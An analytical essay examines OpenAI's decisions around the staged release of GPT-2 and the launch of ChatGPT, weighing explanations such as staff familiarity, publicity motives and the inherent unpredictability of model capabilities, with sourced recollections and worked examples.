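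One quiet release is too little evidence to tell whether the developer in the example was right to put the chance of serious misuse at 5 per cent. If the true chance was 5 per cent, 95 in 100 such releases would pass without serious misuse. If it was only 1 per cent, in which case the delay was a waste, 99 in 100 would. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would be only 51 per cent confident in the lower one after one quiet release. It would take about 60 similar releases without serious misuse to make 5 per cent look doubtful, because a run that long would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening if that figure were right.

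OpenAI's defenders can't cite the lack of misuse as proof that the precaution was right. A developer could also excuse any delay by arguing that a lack of misuse doesn't prove the delay wrong. A better test is whether the developer had good reasons for its estimate at the time. In February 2019, OpenAI published no estimate of how likely misuse was or how much harm it would do, so outsiders have nothing to check. The calculation shows that a sensible person could have withheld GPT-2, but not that OpenAI's staff had weighed the likelihood and the harm well.

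### The dispute of March 2025

Six years later, OpenAI partly accepted the critics' view. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its earlier belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. If that were true, a company could prepare only by practicing on weak systems as though they were much stronger. OpenAI said it now expected steady progress, in which a developer makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and learning from it.

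Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, publicly praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that no part of the decision to withhold the model had rested on expecting a sudden jump. He called the incremental release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and wrote that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

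OpenAI's publications from 2019 support Brundage's account of its motive. The February announcement gave fake news and abusive text as reasons for withholding the model, and Solaiman and colleagues added impersonation by email. People might have misused GPT-2 itself in these ways, without any later leap to human-level AI. The publications also describe gradual change. Solaiman and colleagues expected larger models to write better and the skill needed to use them to fall over time, and OpenAI predicted in an August post that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". Brundage helped write the 2019 report, so it naturally agrees with him, but he wrote it long before the dispute.

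OpenAI's account is also partly right. The company did treat GPT-2 as practice for more powerful systems. It called the decision an experiment and completed the last stage of the release in November largely as an example to others, which was more caution than GPT-2 alone required. But rehearsing makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual, because more dangerous models will come either way and developers will need to know how to handle them. The 2019 publications therefore support OpenAI's claim that it was rehearsing, but not its explanation of why. Some staff may have privately expected a sudden jump, which public documents can't rule out.

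Brundage's "100%" is also too strong, since OpenAI did not adopt staged release until May. Publishing weights in stages also differs from OpenAI's later practice of offering a hosted model, which the company can change or withdraw.

OpenAI may have revised this passage after publishing it. In the version thezvi quotes, OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, but the company's page now reads "initially didn't release". If so, OpenAI corrected the impression that it had never released the model but kept the explanation that Brundage disputed.

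Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, raised a more general objection to OpenAI's new view. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. GPT-2 was so much larger than its predecessor that even someone who expected steady long-run progress could still have thought this step big enough to justify waiting.

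Brundage was less worried about the history than about how OpenAI might use it. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless it has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". A developer who followed that rule would never delay over a 5 per cent chance of harm, however great the harm might be. OpenAI's post does not state such a rule. It says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that the company might limit a risky model to trusted users. But the only past decision it offers as an example of too much caution is GPT-2, where the lack of visible harm would make caution look foolish even if it had been justified.

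## The case that ChatGPT's builders judged the model and not the product

The people who built ChatGPT knew its abilities and faults better than anyone, yet hardly any of them expected it to attract much public attention. Most of the explanations they have given since amount to saying that they judged the language model, which was already familiar inside OpenAI, and gave less thought to how the product would seem to people who had never used anything like it.

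OpenAI almost did not release ChatGPT. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), it grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 project that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked WebGPT's conversational format and gave GPT-3.5 a similar one. But early testers did not know what to talk to the chatbot about, as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data and returned to the general chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary". John Schulman, a cofounder, and Altman wanted to release it quickly, while some of their colleagues preferred to wait for something more polished.

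### What the staff expected

The day before the launch, Brockman told staff to expect "No more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) quotes the remark from The New York Times, which printed it a year after he made it.

Other employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT, and accounts of their guesses differ. One employee told The Atlantic that staff had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most people guessed between 10,000 and 50,000. Someone suggested a million, and colleagues called that wildly optimistic. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), 100,000 was instead the number of users OpenAI prepared server capacity for, to be on the safe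 side.

The accounts may describe a bet, a poll and an engineering plan, or they may be different memories of one set of guesses. They conflict mainly over whether anyone guessed a million. The two reports of 100,000 are not fully independent, because Hao also co-wrote the Atlantic article. If Hao has the server capacity right, it is the most informative of the three figures, because capacity costs money and engineers normally allow for more users than they expect.

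Some staff still doubted on the evening before its release that ChatGPT was good enough. In a podcast published by OpenAI (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, who runs the product, told BG2Pod, an investors' podcast, that ChatGPT was free because it was "intended to be a demo" and the company was going to wind it down after a month.

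| Expectation | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language interfaces will be "a big deal" | Altman's public posts on launch day | Record made at the time |
| One thread with 5,000 likes | Brockman's remark to staff the day before | Made at the time, published a year later |
| 10,000 to 50,000 users, with one guess of a million | Slack poll | Made at the time, described two years later |
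| At most 100,000 users in the first week | One employee's account of a betting pool | Later recollection |
| Servers for 100,000 users | Hao's book | Later account |
| About half of ten answers acceptable | Chen on Sutskever's test | Later recollection |
| Close the demo after a month | Turley | Later recollection |
| Nobody "that enamored" with ChatGPT | Brockman, early 2023 | Later recollection |

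Brockman made the last of these remarks to Forbes, and Nolan quotes the rest of it in *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*: "None of us were like, 'This is really useful.'" That can't be quite true of everyone, since Schulman said in March 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, though not at "this level of mainstream popularity". After a big surprise, people may also remember having been more doubtful than they were. But Brockman made his forecast before the surprise, and it agrees with the recollections. There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI expected a small audience, but weaker evidence that everybody there thought little of the product.

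### Why they expected so little

Four people who worked on ChatGPT gave their explanations to MIT Technology Review in March 2023, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Jan Leike, who led the team that worked on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities, as measured by standard tests, were not much different from its predecessors'. Liam Fedus said the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

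OpenAI also already had a much better model. Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026 that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022. Whenever OpenAI has a new model, he said, "All we see is just flaws in the previous one". He was sure that GPT-4 would change the world, and he wanted ChatGPT out first mainly so that engineers could test the servers and software under real use before GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. He called his failure to see that people would love GPT-3.5 a "prediction error". According to Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*, he had also posted on ChatGPT's first anniversary that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4.

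The history of chatbots was discouraging too. Fedus thought the odds were against ChatGPT because so many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed. The best-known failure was Tay, which Microsoft withdrew after trolls on Twitter taught it to post offensive messages. When OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, it attracted almost no interest.

In mid-November, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. It produced false research in convincing scientific prose, and Meta took the public demo down after three days. Fedus later recalled this happening a week before ChatGPT's launch, though it was closer to two. ChatGPT also made things up, so the team had reason to worry. Christina Kim, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Verge that the team expected either total indifference or active contempt.

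Galactica's reception was a good guide to the criticism ChatGPT would receive, but not to its popularity. People complained about ChatGPT's inaccuracies and many schools banned it, but users kept coming. One likely reason is that they expected less of it. Meta had offered Galactica to scientists as an aid to their work, and they judged it by whether they could rely on it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, similarly told Heaven that a single false statement caused far more trouble in a search engine than in "a playful chatbot".

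### From capability to uptake

OpenAI's staff may have reasoned from the models already on the API. Those models were about as capable as ChatGPT's and had attracted little attention except from programmers, so ChatGPT would probably also attract a small audience, mostly people who already followed AI. This conclusion follows only if the other things that affect uptake stayed the same, and OpenAI had changed almost all of them.

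| What uptake depends on | Earlier models on the API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the system | Mainly programmers | Almost anyone with a web browser |
| What it costs | A charge for use | Nothing |
| How easy it is to use | Users often had to word a prompt carefully | Users could ask in ordinary language, then correct the reply in their next message |
| How easily results spread | Mostly inside other companies' products | As screenshots of short conversations |

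Some of this was luck. In *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky counts the lack of a waiting list among the "accidental decisions" behind the product's success. With a waiting list, OpenAI could have kept its servers running by turning away most of the first million people.

The effects of these factors can multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model on an API has 10,000 users, and that opening it to the public, making it free, making it easier to use and making its results easier to share would each triple that number. Together, these changes would multiply the number of users by 81, to 810,000, without changing the model's score on a standard test of ability.

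Schulman's account fits this explanation well. He called ChatGPT "more accessible and usable" than its predecessors and remembered screenshots of it filling his Twitter feed after launch. But OpenAI had also changed the model by training it on sample conversations, which Fedus said "had a big positive impact". Schulman thought that ChatGPT was better at working out what a user wanted. Part of its ease of use therefore came from the model and would have remained on a different website. The staff's mistake was to rely on tests of whether a model could answer set questions, which did not measure most of what made ChatGPT pleasant to talk to.

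This explanation also came after the event. OpenAI did not release one version with a fee and another without, or compare a chat window with a plain text box, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. In March 2023, Leike said of ChatGPT's popularity, "we don't understand. We don't know."

### The curse of knowledge

Chen offered a more psychological explanation on OpenAI's podcast. He said that people who build these models "so rapidly adapt to the capabilities" that they struggle to imagine how the models look to someone who has not watched their training. Agarwal had likewise said in 2023 that staff worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders could find them.

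Economists and psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. The term comes from an experiment by Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber, *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They gave one group of people financial information about real companies and asked them to forecast each company's earnings. A second group received the same information, learned what the companies had actually earned, and had to guess the first group's average forecast. The researchers paid more for accurate guesses, so the second group had good reason to ignore the actual earnings, but its guesses still leaned towards them. The researchers also had people who knew the actual earnings trade assets whose value depended on the first group's forecasts, and trading cut the bias by about half.

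OpenAI's staff had a similar task, predicting the reactions of people who knew much less than they did. They knew GPT-3.5's faults and how much better GPT-4 was, and they seem to have expected the public to react as though it knew too. The trading result suggests that a betting pool among employees might have reduced this bias but would not have eliminated it.

OpenAI's staff, though, had a harder task than the people in the experiment, who had to estimate an exact number for what others believed about a company's earnings. The staff had to predict what millions of strangers would enjoy, which is harder even for someone with no inside knowledge to set aside. Brockman's "prediction error" also sounds more like ordinary contrast. A person who has just driven a fast car will find a slower one dull, even with no mistaken idea of what other drivers know.

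A bigger problem for the curse-of-knowledge explanation is that people without inside knowledge were unimpressed too. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had about 200 testers for the unreleased ChatGPT and had to pay them to use it. The Verge describes a trial with about 50 friends and relatives, whom Turley emailed every day. Fedus recalled that about 10 per cent of them used it daily. If the public had responded like the average tester, Brockman's forecast would have been reasonable.

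But a few of the testers liked ChatGPT very much. Kim remembered two, both founders of companies, who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Ten per cent of 50 people is only five, but on a free public website such enthusiasts matter more than the rest, because they come back and show their friends, while people who are bored leave. Brockman now says that anyone who looked closely could have seen signs of a successful product, but not anyone who "zoomed out". The team at OpenAI had useful evidence about demand, but most of them seem to have paid more attention to the average tester than to the enthusiasts.

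The staff kept underestimating ChatGPT after seeing how the public reacted. Turley recalled that on the first day he wondered whether the user counter was broken, and that by the third he accepted that ChatGPT was going viral but thought it was "definitely gonna die off". Andrew Mayne, who presents OpenAI's podcast, remembered Altman saying at the company's Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down. By then nobody had to imagine how outsiders would see the product. The staff probably assumed that ChatGPT would fade as most internet crazes do. That is a sensible guess about crazes in general, and it has little to do with knowing too much about language models.

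### The size of the error and what it cost

A million people signed up within five days, ten times the highest guess in the betting pool for a full week. Most guesses in the Slack poll were even lower, between 10,000 and 50,000. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", or about a tenth. ChatGPT had far more than a million users by then, so if he remembered correctly, he had been more optimistic than most of his staff.

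Estimates for the first two months vary. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gives 100 million users in January 2023, and Teo reports a similar figure from Similarweb, a company that estimates visits to websites. The Verge says only that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. Some of the gap may come from counting visitors in one case and accounts in the other. Later figures count weekly users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had planned to close after a month. There were 300 million in December 2024, 700 million in August 2025 and, according to Brockman, a billion in September 2026, which is more than a tenth of the world's population.

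The most visible consequence was that ChatGPT kept breaking down. Users in Japan overwhelmed the servers within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep. OpenAI ran out of graphics processors and database connections, and Brockman recalled that the login system became a serious bottleneck. Researchers had written more efficient code for running the model, but the public version did not use it, so engineers hurried to add it. Turley's team put up an error page with a poem about the site being down, which he thought GPT-3 had written, and used it as a stopgap through the Christmas holiday.

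ChatGPT's popularity was also expensive. Altman said that each chat cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing, and Kahn estimated that the total was probably many millions of dollars a month. OpenAI was already heading for a loss of about $545 million in 2022, according to documents Kahn saw. OpenAI could bear these costs because it could add servers and could have closed the site if necessary.

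OpenAI's safety preparations are harder to judge because accounts of them differ. The Atlantic reported that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. The Verge says that the team spent much of its last two weeks looking for dangerous behaviour, and Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the model, along with outside groups. Both accounts may be partly true, since staff could have helped with the tests without knowing the launch date, but Leike was probably exaggerating when he said "everybody".

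The staff knew about most of the faults that the public found. Agarwal said that users' tricks for getting round ChatGPT's refusals had not surprised her team, but that its popularity had made known problems critical. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, to use another invented figure, then 50,000 conversations a day produce five bad ones, and 10 million produce a thousand. Schulman, however, admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics. He thought that the team could have chosen some of its training data better if it had known.

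OpenAI's board does not seem to have prepared for the launch either. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Managers who expected a minor demo of an old model might not have thought it worth the directors' time. But Toner gave the episode as an example of Altman withholding information from the board, and if she is right, it is weak evidence of what he expected of ChatGPT.

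### What OpenAI had written about interfaces

OpenAI had described the importance of easy access three years earlier. In their report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues listed better tools for using language models as one of four trends to watch. They named two websites, TalktoTransformer and Write With Transformer, and predicted that such tools would "broaden the number of actors who can use language models". They also listed chatbots, under entertainment, among the things people had already built with GPT-2.

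In the report, Solaiman and colleagues called better tools "complementary" to better models. They did not warn that the interface could matter more than the model, and later events suggest that "complementary" was the right word. TalktoTransformer put GPT-2 on a simple web page in 2019, but GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text, and the site did not attract a mass audience. The GPT-3.5 models were far more capable, but they spent most of 2022 on the API without becoming famous. ChatGPT combined a capable model with an easy way to use it.

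The 2019 report and Altman's launch-day post weaken any claim that people at OpenAI had never thought about interfaces. They understood the principle but did not turn it into a forecast for their own product. The report would not have helped much, because it predicted that more people would use language models but not how many or when. An employee who agreed with all of it could still have answered 50,000 in the Slack poll.

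In discussing misuse, Solaiman and colleagues compared a future public tool for generating text to an app for making fake videos and a program for knocking websites offline, both of which had let people with no technical skill do harm that once required some. By that reasoning, a model becomes riskier when more people can use it, even if the model stays the same. Yet when OpenAI assessed ChatGPT's risks in 2022, it reasoned mainly from the model. Agarwal said that her colleagues had not thought of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already available and they considered it safe enough. Schulman's standard was that ChatGPT should be more truthful and safer than the language models already in use. Those models had mostly reached the public through programmers, who could test them and add their own safeguards. But ChatGPT's users dealt with the model directly, and many had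 never used one before.

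## The case that the public framing served the company

A cynical view of OpenAI's public statements about GPT-2 and ChatGPT is that neither was a sincere forecast. Critics who say the company feared GPT-2 too much, and employees who say they expected too little of ChatGPT, both accept that it meant what it said. According to the cynical view, OpenAI told reporters in 2019 that it had built something frightening because it was a little-known laboratory that needed attention and money. By late 2022 it had a chatbot with obvious faults and believed a rival was working on one too. Calling the chatbot a research preview lowered expectations, excused the faults in advance and let OpenAI launch without fixing them first. On this view there are no opposite errors to explain, because the company was not trying to predict anything.

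### The publicity charge of 2019

Many machine-learning researchers thought the GPT-2 announcement was a deliberate attempt to create hype, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a 2019 online post, describes "publicity stunt" as the main response that the news and Twitter had "selected for". Its prominence there may not mean that most researchers believed it.

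Lowe set out the theory in full, though he did not hold it himself. In his account, OpenAI knew that reporters write more about research when they can say that AI is dangerous, so it withheld the model to get alarming stories. These would make the laboratory better known and its safety work seem more valuable. Fame would probably also bring in donations, since OpenAI was a non-profit. Shevlane adds that OpenAI was moving away from non-profit status that year and raising capital, so onlookers suspected it was trying to impress investors.

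OpenAI's handling of the press added to the suspicion. It emailed selected journalists in advance, under an embargo that barred them from publishing before a set time, and let some of them try the model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. He concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* conceded that embargoes are normal, but complained that half of the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, which naturally led reporters to conflate the two. It accused OpenAI of manipulating the press "whether intentional or not", so its accusation does not establish that OpenAI had a deliberate strategy.

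OpenAI had a press strategy, which Jack Clark, its policy director, described on the day of the announcement. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, he compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not lead their publicity with the leak. OpenAI put the danger first because it knew that journalists thought the drawbacks of AI were getting too little coverage and would like this approach. Clark hoped that a better discussion would follow. But "slightly leaky mower" is a mild comparison, which suggests that he was not trying to terrify the public.

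Rivalry mattered in 2019 too. That January, Google researchers published a post about a related model and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that he and his colleagues read the post and realised that other people were about to start discussing such systems. He remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this." His account is the best evidence for the publicity theory, because it shows OpenAI hurrying to shape the debate. But someone who sincerely believes in a danger also wants to describe it before a competitor presents it as an exciting feature.

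The researchers' suspicion is weaker evidence than it seems. As Shevlane points out, a laboratory that warns about a new capability is also claiming credit for inventing it. Academics already resented how well industrial laboratories promoted their papers, so they would probably have taken any warning from OpenAI as boasting.

### Marcus and "scare, hype, release"

Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science and a frequent critic of AI companies, revived the charge in 2026, this time against Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he recalled that Anthropic had called its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release and held hushed meetings in Washington, after which its valuation jumped. Two months later it added some guardrails and sold access to anyone who could pay. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, who all later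 moved to Anthropic, had helped write the 2019 GPT-2 post. Marcus summed up the pattern as "Scare, hype, release" and wrote that they had been running "literally the same play for seven years".

The people who tested Mythos are the ones to judge how dangerous it was. The sequence of events did happen, but an honest developer would go through the same one. It would warn people, reporters would write about the warning, and the developer would study the model or add safeguards before releasing it. Marcus treats the eventual release as proof that the fear was fake, but a company that delays a product to make it safer also intends to release it. To distinguish a sincere warning from a fake one, one would have to know what the company did during the delay.

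His argument also doesn't cover ChatGPT. The three people he names had left OpenAI by 2022, and the managers who remained launched the chatbot with little alarm or hype. Anyone who wants to explain both releases by self-interest has to propose a different strategy for ChatGPT.

### Comparing words with costly acts

A company's public statements can't show whether it believes them. Governments have the same difficulty with one another, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that they use "costly signals". These are pledges or actions for which a government will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through, so other governments have more reason to believe it.

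The same idea can help distinguish strategy from misjudgement after the event. One can look for something the company did that would have hurt it if its public statements were false. Private actions are better evidence, since a company may make a public sacrifice for show.

Suppose a restaurant owner tells everyone he expects a quiet Saturday. He probably believes it if he has scheduled two waiters, because he will lose customers if the place fills up, but if he has scheduled twenty, he has some other reason for saying it.

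### What OpenAI did about GPT-2

OpenAI's staff worried about GPT-2 before there was any publicity to gain. The senior member Shevlane interviewed remembered colleagues telling him not to release it before the American elections of November 2018, three months before the announcement. That winter, in an airport, he used GPT-2 to write fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples on the company's Slack and said which ones had come out on the first try, so that he would not mislead his colleagues by picking the best. The samples alarmed them further. People who were only pretending to worry would have had no reason to do this among themselves. But this evidence depends on the memory of someone who helped make the decision and wanted to defend it.

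OpenAI gained a lot of publicity. MIT Technology Review wrote that GPT-2 "catapulted" it into the public eye. Within days, a researcher wrote in a post carried by Zeus News that nearly every news site had run some version of the story.

OpenAI also made enemies among the researchers it might want to hire or work with. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalled that the release was "extremely unpopular" and that some people saw it as "weird marketing for a trinket". OpenAI seems to have expected this, as the senior member told Shevlane that "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out".

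But OpenAI could still have been seeking publicity, despite the hostility. If it wanted to be famous among investors and politicians, that fame was worth the contempt of some professors. Researchers' jokes also prolonged the publicity.

OpenAI's later work is more persuasive evidence that it wanted more than publicity. The headlines came in the first week, and a company that wanted only headlines could have stopped there. OpenAI instead spent months on its partner studies and search for misuse, and then published results that made its original alarm look premature. In March 2019 its staff helped the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and non-profits, to organise a dinner at which researchers and managers discussed whether laboratories should check their papers for possible misuse. The guests did not agree, and a dinner like that brings a company little publicity. OpenAI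 might have done some of this work to make its original alarm look respectable, but that would have taken more effort than a publicity stunt was worth.

OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that the reasons were basically the same as for GPT-2, since the company was unsure how people might misuse the model. CLIP caused far less alarm than GPT-2 had in 2019. OpenAI would have had little reason to repeat staged release quietly if its only use had been to frighten reporters.

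The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI was worried and also wanted attention. The senior member said nearly as much when he told Shevlane that withholding the model was partly about misuse and partly "a symbolic thing", meant to show that a laboratory could depart from the usual practice. The test can't measure how worried the staff were. OpenAI could have sincerely feared a small danger and presented it in a way that made it look large.

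### What OpenAI did about ChatGPT

The private evidence about ChatGPT is clearer. If OpenAI's managers had secretly expected millions of users, they would hardly have prepared servers for only about 100,000, as Hao reports, and left many visitors with an error page. A shortage of graphics processors does not explain this well, because OpenAI could easily have used a waiting list and didn't. Employees also guessed low among themselves, when they had no public to impress.

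Turley's recollection that OpenAI planned to close the demo after a month supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. The plan didn't commit OpenAI to anything, and the company could drop it as soon as ChatGPT became popular.

So OpenAI did expect a small audience, but the label "research preview" could still have been strategic, because the company may also have wanted that audience to be forgiving. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's managers took care to present the launch as a low-key research preview, not a product. The label was useful to them, but it was also mostly accurate. OpenAI did want feedback, and the faults it listed in the announcement were real. Listing them did OpenAI little harm, so we can't tell from the list whether it was being candid, making excuses, or both.

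### The rumour about Anthropic

The Atlantic also reported that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that in November 2022 managers told employees they would have to launch their own within weeks.

Competition explains the timing. Some of the staff wanted to polish the chatbot first, and without a rival OpenAI might have waited. The hurry may also explain some of the modesty, since a team that has had only a few weeks has more faults to apologise for. Brockman's stated reason for launching early, which reflects better on the company, was to test the servers before GPT-4 arrived, and that may also have mattered. The Atlantic's article appeared days after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, when the people talking to reporters had strong feelings about how he ran the company.

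Competition does not explain why the staff expected so few users. If anything, it makes the low forecast stranger, because a company doesn't usually race for a market it thinks hardly exists. The managers who ordered the launch may have expected more users than the employees who placed the bets did. Altman, at least, seems to have been more optimistic than most of his staff. But the decision about how many servers to prepare suggests that the managers' hopes were not very high either. They may have wanted the prestige of being first, or to get users' data before Anthropic did, and neither aim required a mass audience.

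The rumour was true, but Anthropic was in less of a hurry than OpenAI feared. CSET's full report on costly signals, published in October 2023, says that Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. The report treats the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic could not recover what it lost by waiting. Toner, who was still an OpenAI director, co-wrote the report, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

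This episode is some evidence against Marcus's argument. In 2022 the three people he names were at Anthropic, which had a powerful chatbot that the public had not seen. They could have sought headlines by announcing that it was too dangerous to release, as he says they did in 2019 and 2026, but they held it back without a public scare.

### Can self-interest explain both?

A self-interested motive does not make a claim false, as Lowe pointed out in 2019. He thought researchers should take the issues OpenAI had raised seriously, even if greed or hype was the main reason it had raised them. He could not prove that OpenAI cared about more than money and influence, but he knew many of the people involved and believed that it did.

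Excitement about a new model can also lead its developers to make sincere claims that serve their company. Clark remembers that everyone at OpenAI became obsessed with GPT-2, and he worries that its "shininess and novelty" clouded their understanding. People that excited about their own invention will easily believe that it is both important and dangerous, and saying so honestly is also good advertising.

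A bigger problem is that almost any statement can serve a company somehow. When OpenAI suggested in a March 2025 post that it had been too cautious about GPT-2, Marcus told Nolan that the post felt like "marketing" and was "a way to hype AGI", meaning human-level AI. He has now read both a warning and a reassurance as hype. He may be right both times, but if alarm and calm both count as evidence for the theory, neither helps us much in judging whether it is true.

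To be useful, the theory would have to predict which kind of statement a company will make. One version might predict that companies warn of danger when they withhold a model and play down the danger when they launch one. That fits GPT-2, ChatGPT and Mythos, but honest companies would follow the same pattern, because they withhold the models they consider dangerous and launch the ones they don't.

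Laboratories do not always warn of danger when doing so would attract attention, which rules out another version of the argument that is easier to check. According to Lowe, a researcher pointed out in 2019 that DeepMind could have made the same fuss about WaveNet, its program for producing realistic human speech, as OpenAI made about GPT-2. DeepMind did not mention the ethical implications in its initial release. Shevlane found that most AI researchers preferred to play down the pace of progress, often because they feared that disappointed funders would abandon the field. If they were right, OpenAI had a self-interested reason to keep quiet about GPT-2 as well as one to frighten people.

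### Later accounts have motives too

Much of the evidence on both sides comes from the recollections of people who also have something to gain. By 2024 Clark was working at Anthropic and arguing against some proposals for strict AI regulation, such as requiring developers to get a licence. His account of 2019, in which well-meaning people made confident claims on thin evidence, supports that argument. He also admits his own mistakes, which makes the account more believable than if he had only criticised others. Brockman and Turley have less to lose by saying that nobody expected ChatGPT to succeed. An accidental success makes a better story than a rush to beat a competitor, and it makes the lack of preparation easier to forgive.

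Statements people made before they knew the outcome are more reliable than later ones. Brundage had his own reputation to protect when he denied, in 2025, that a belief in sudden progress lay behind the caution over GPT-2. But he had no such motive six years earlier, on the day GPT-2 was announced, when he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world".

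## The case that no one could have forecast the effects

OpenAI's staff may have misjudged their releases because of fear, familiarity or self-interest, but it is also possible that nobody could have forecast the effects. Those effects depend on what many other people decide to do with a model, and a developer can't predict those decisions by testing the model, however thoroughly. If so, OpenAI's staff were guessing about both GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and anyone else would have been guessing too.

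It is easy to argue that no one could have known the effects of these releases in advance, but hard to argue that no one could have thought them reasonably likely. Probably nobody in November 2022 could have known that ChatGPT would have a million users within five days, but that doesn't mean nobody could have given a million users a reasonable chance. Someone in OpenAI's Slack poll apparently suggested that number.

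### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, published nine months before ChatGPT, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) gave a technical reason to expect surprises. They worked at Anthropic, and some, including Clark and Dario Amodei, had helped OpenAI announce GPT-2. Their argument starts from something engineers can predict very well.

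A model's loss is a number that measures how badly it predicts text, and engineers train the model by reducing it. When they increase a model's size, its training data and the computing they spend on it together, loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law. In its simplest form,

*loss = a × size^(−b)*,

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* were 0.07, to take an invented value, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 15 per cent, so a loss of 4 would fall to 3.4 and then to 2.9. A company can therefore work out roughly how good a model will be on average before it pays to train it, which makes a large model a fairly safe investment.

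But loss is an average over a vast range of text. A particular ability can stay near zero for a long time and then jump. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. They give three examples of such jumps from earlier papers.

| Task | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
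| Multiple-choice test of language understanding (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion, where guessing would score 25% | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Some of the suddenness may come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an addition has a four-digit answer and the model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. At 30 per cent per digit, it gets the whole answer right 0.8 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). At 53 per cent per digit the figure is 8 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 81 per cent. The per-digit rates are invented, but the whole-answer rates come close to GPT-3's results, and they jump even though the per-digit rates rise fairly steadily. A developer who scored each digit separately might have seen the ability coming.

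That helps only with tasks the developer has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues point to AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on a version of GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could make it discuss anything, so they could use the game to access the model's full range of abilities.

For their own demonstration, the researchers asked language models to predict which defendants would reoffend, a use they think nobody should adopt. The data covered people arrested in one Florida county. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent achieved by COMPAS, a program built for the job. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's 1.92. The researchers had not built the model to assess defendants,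 and they would not have known about the ability or the bias without running this test.

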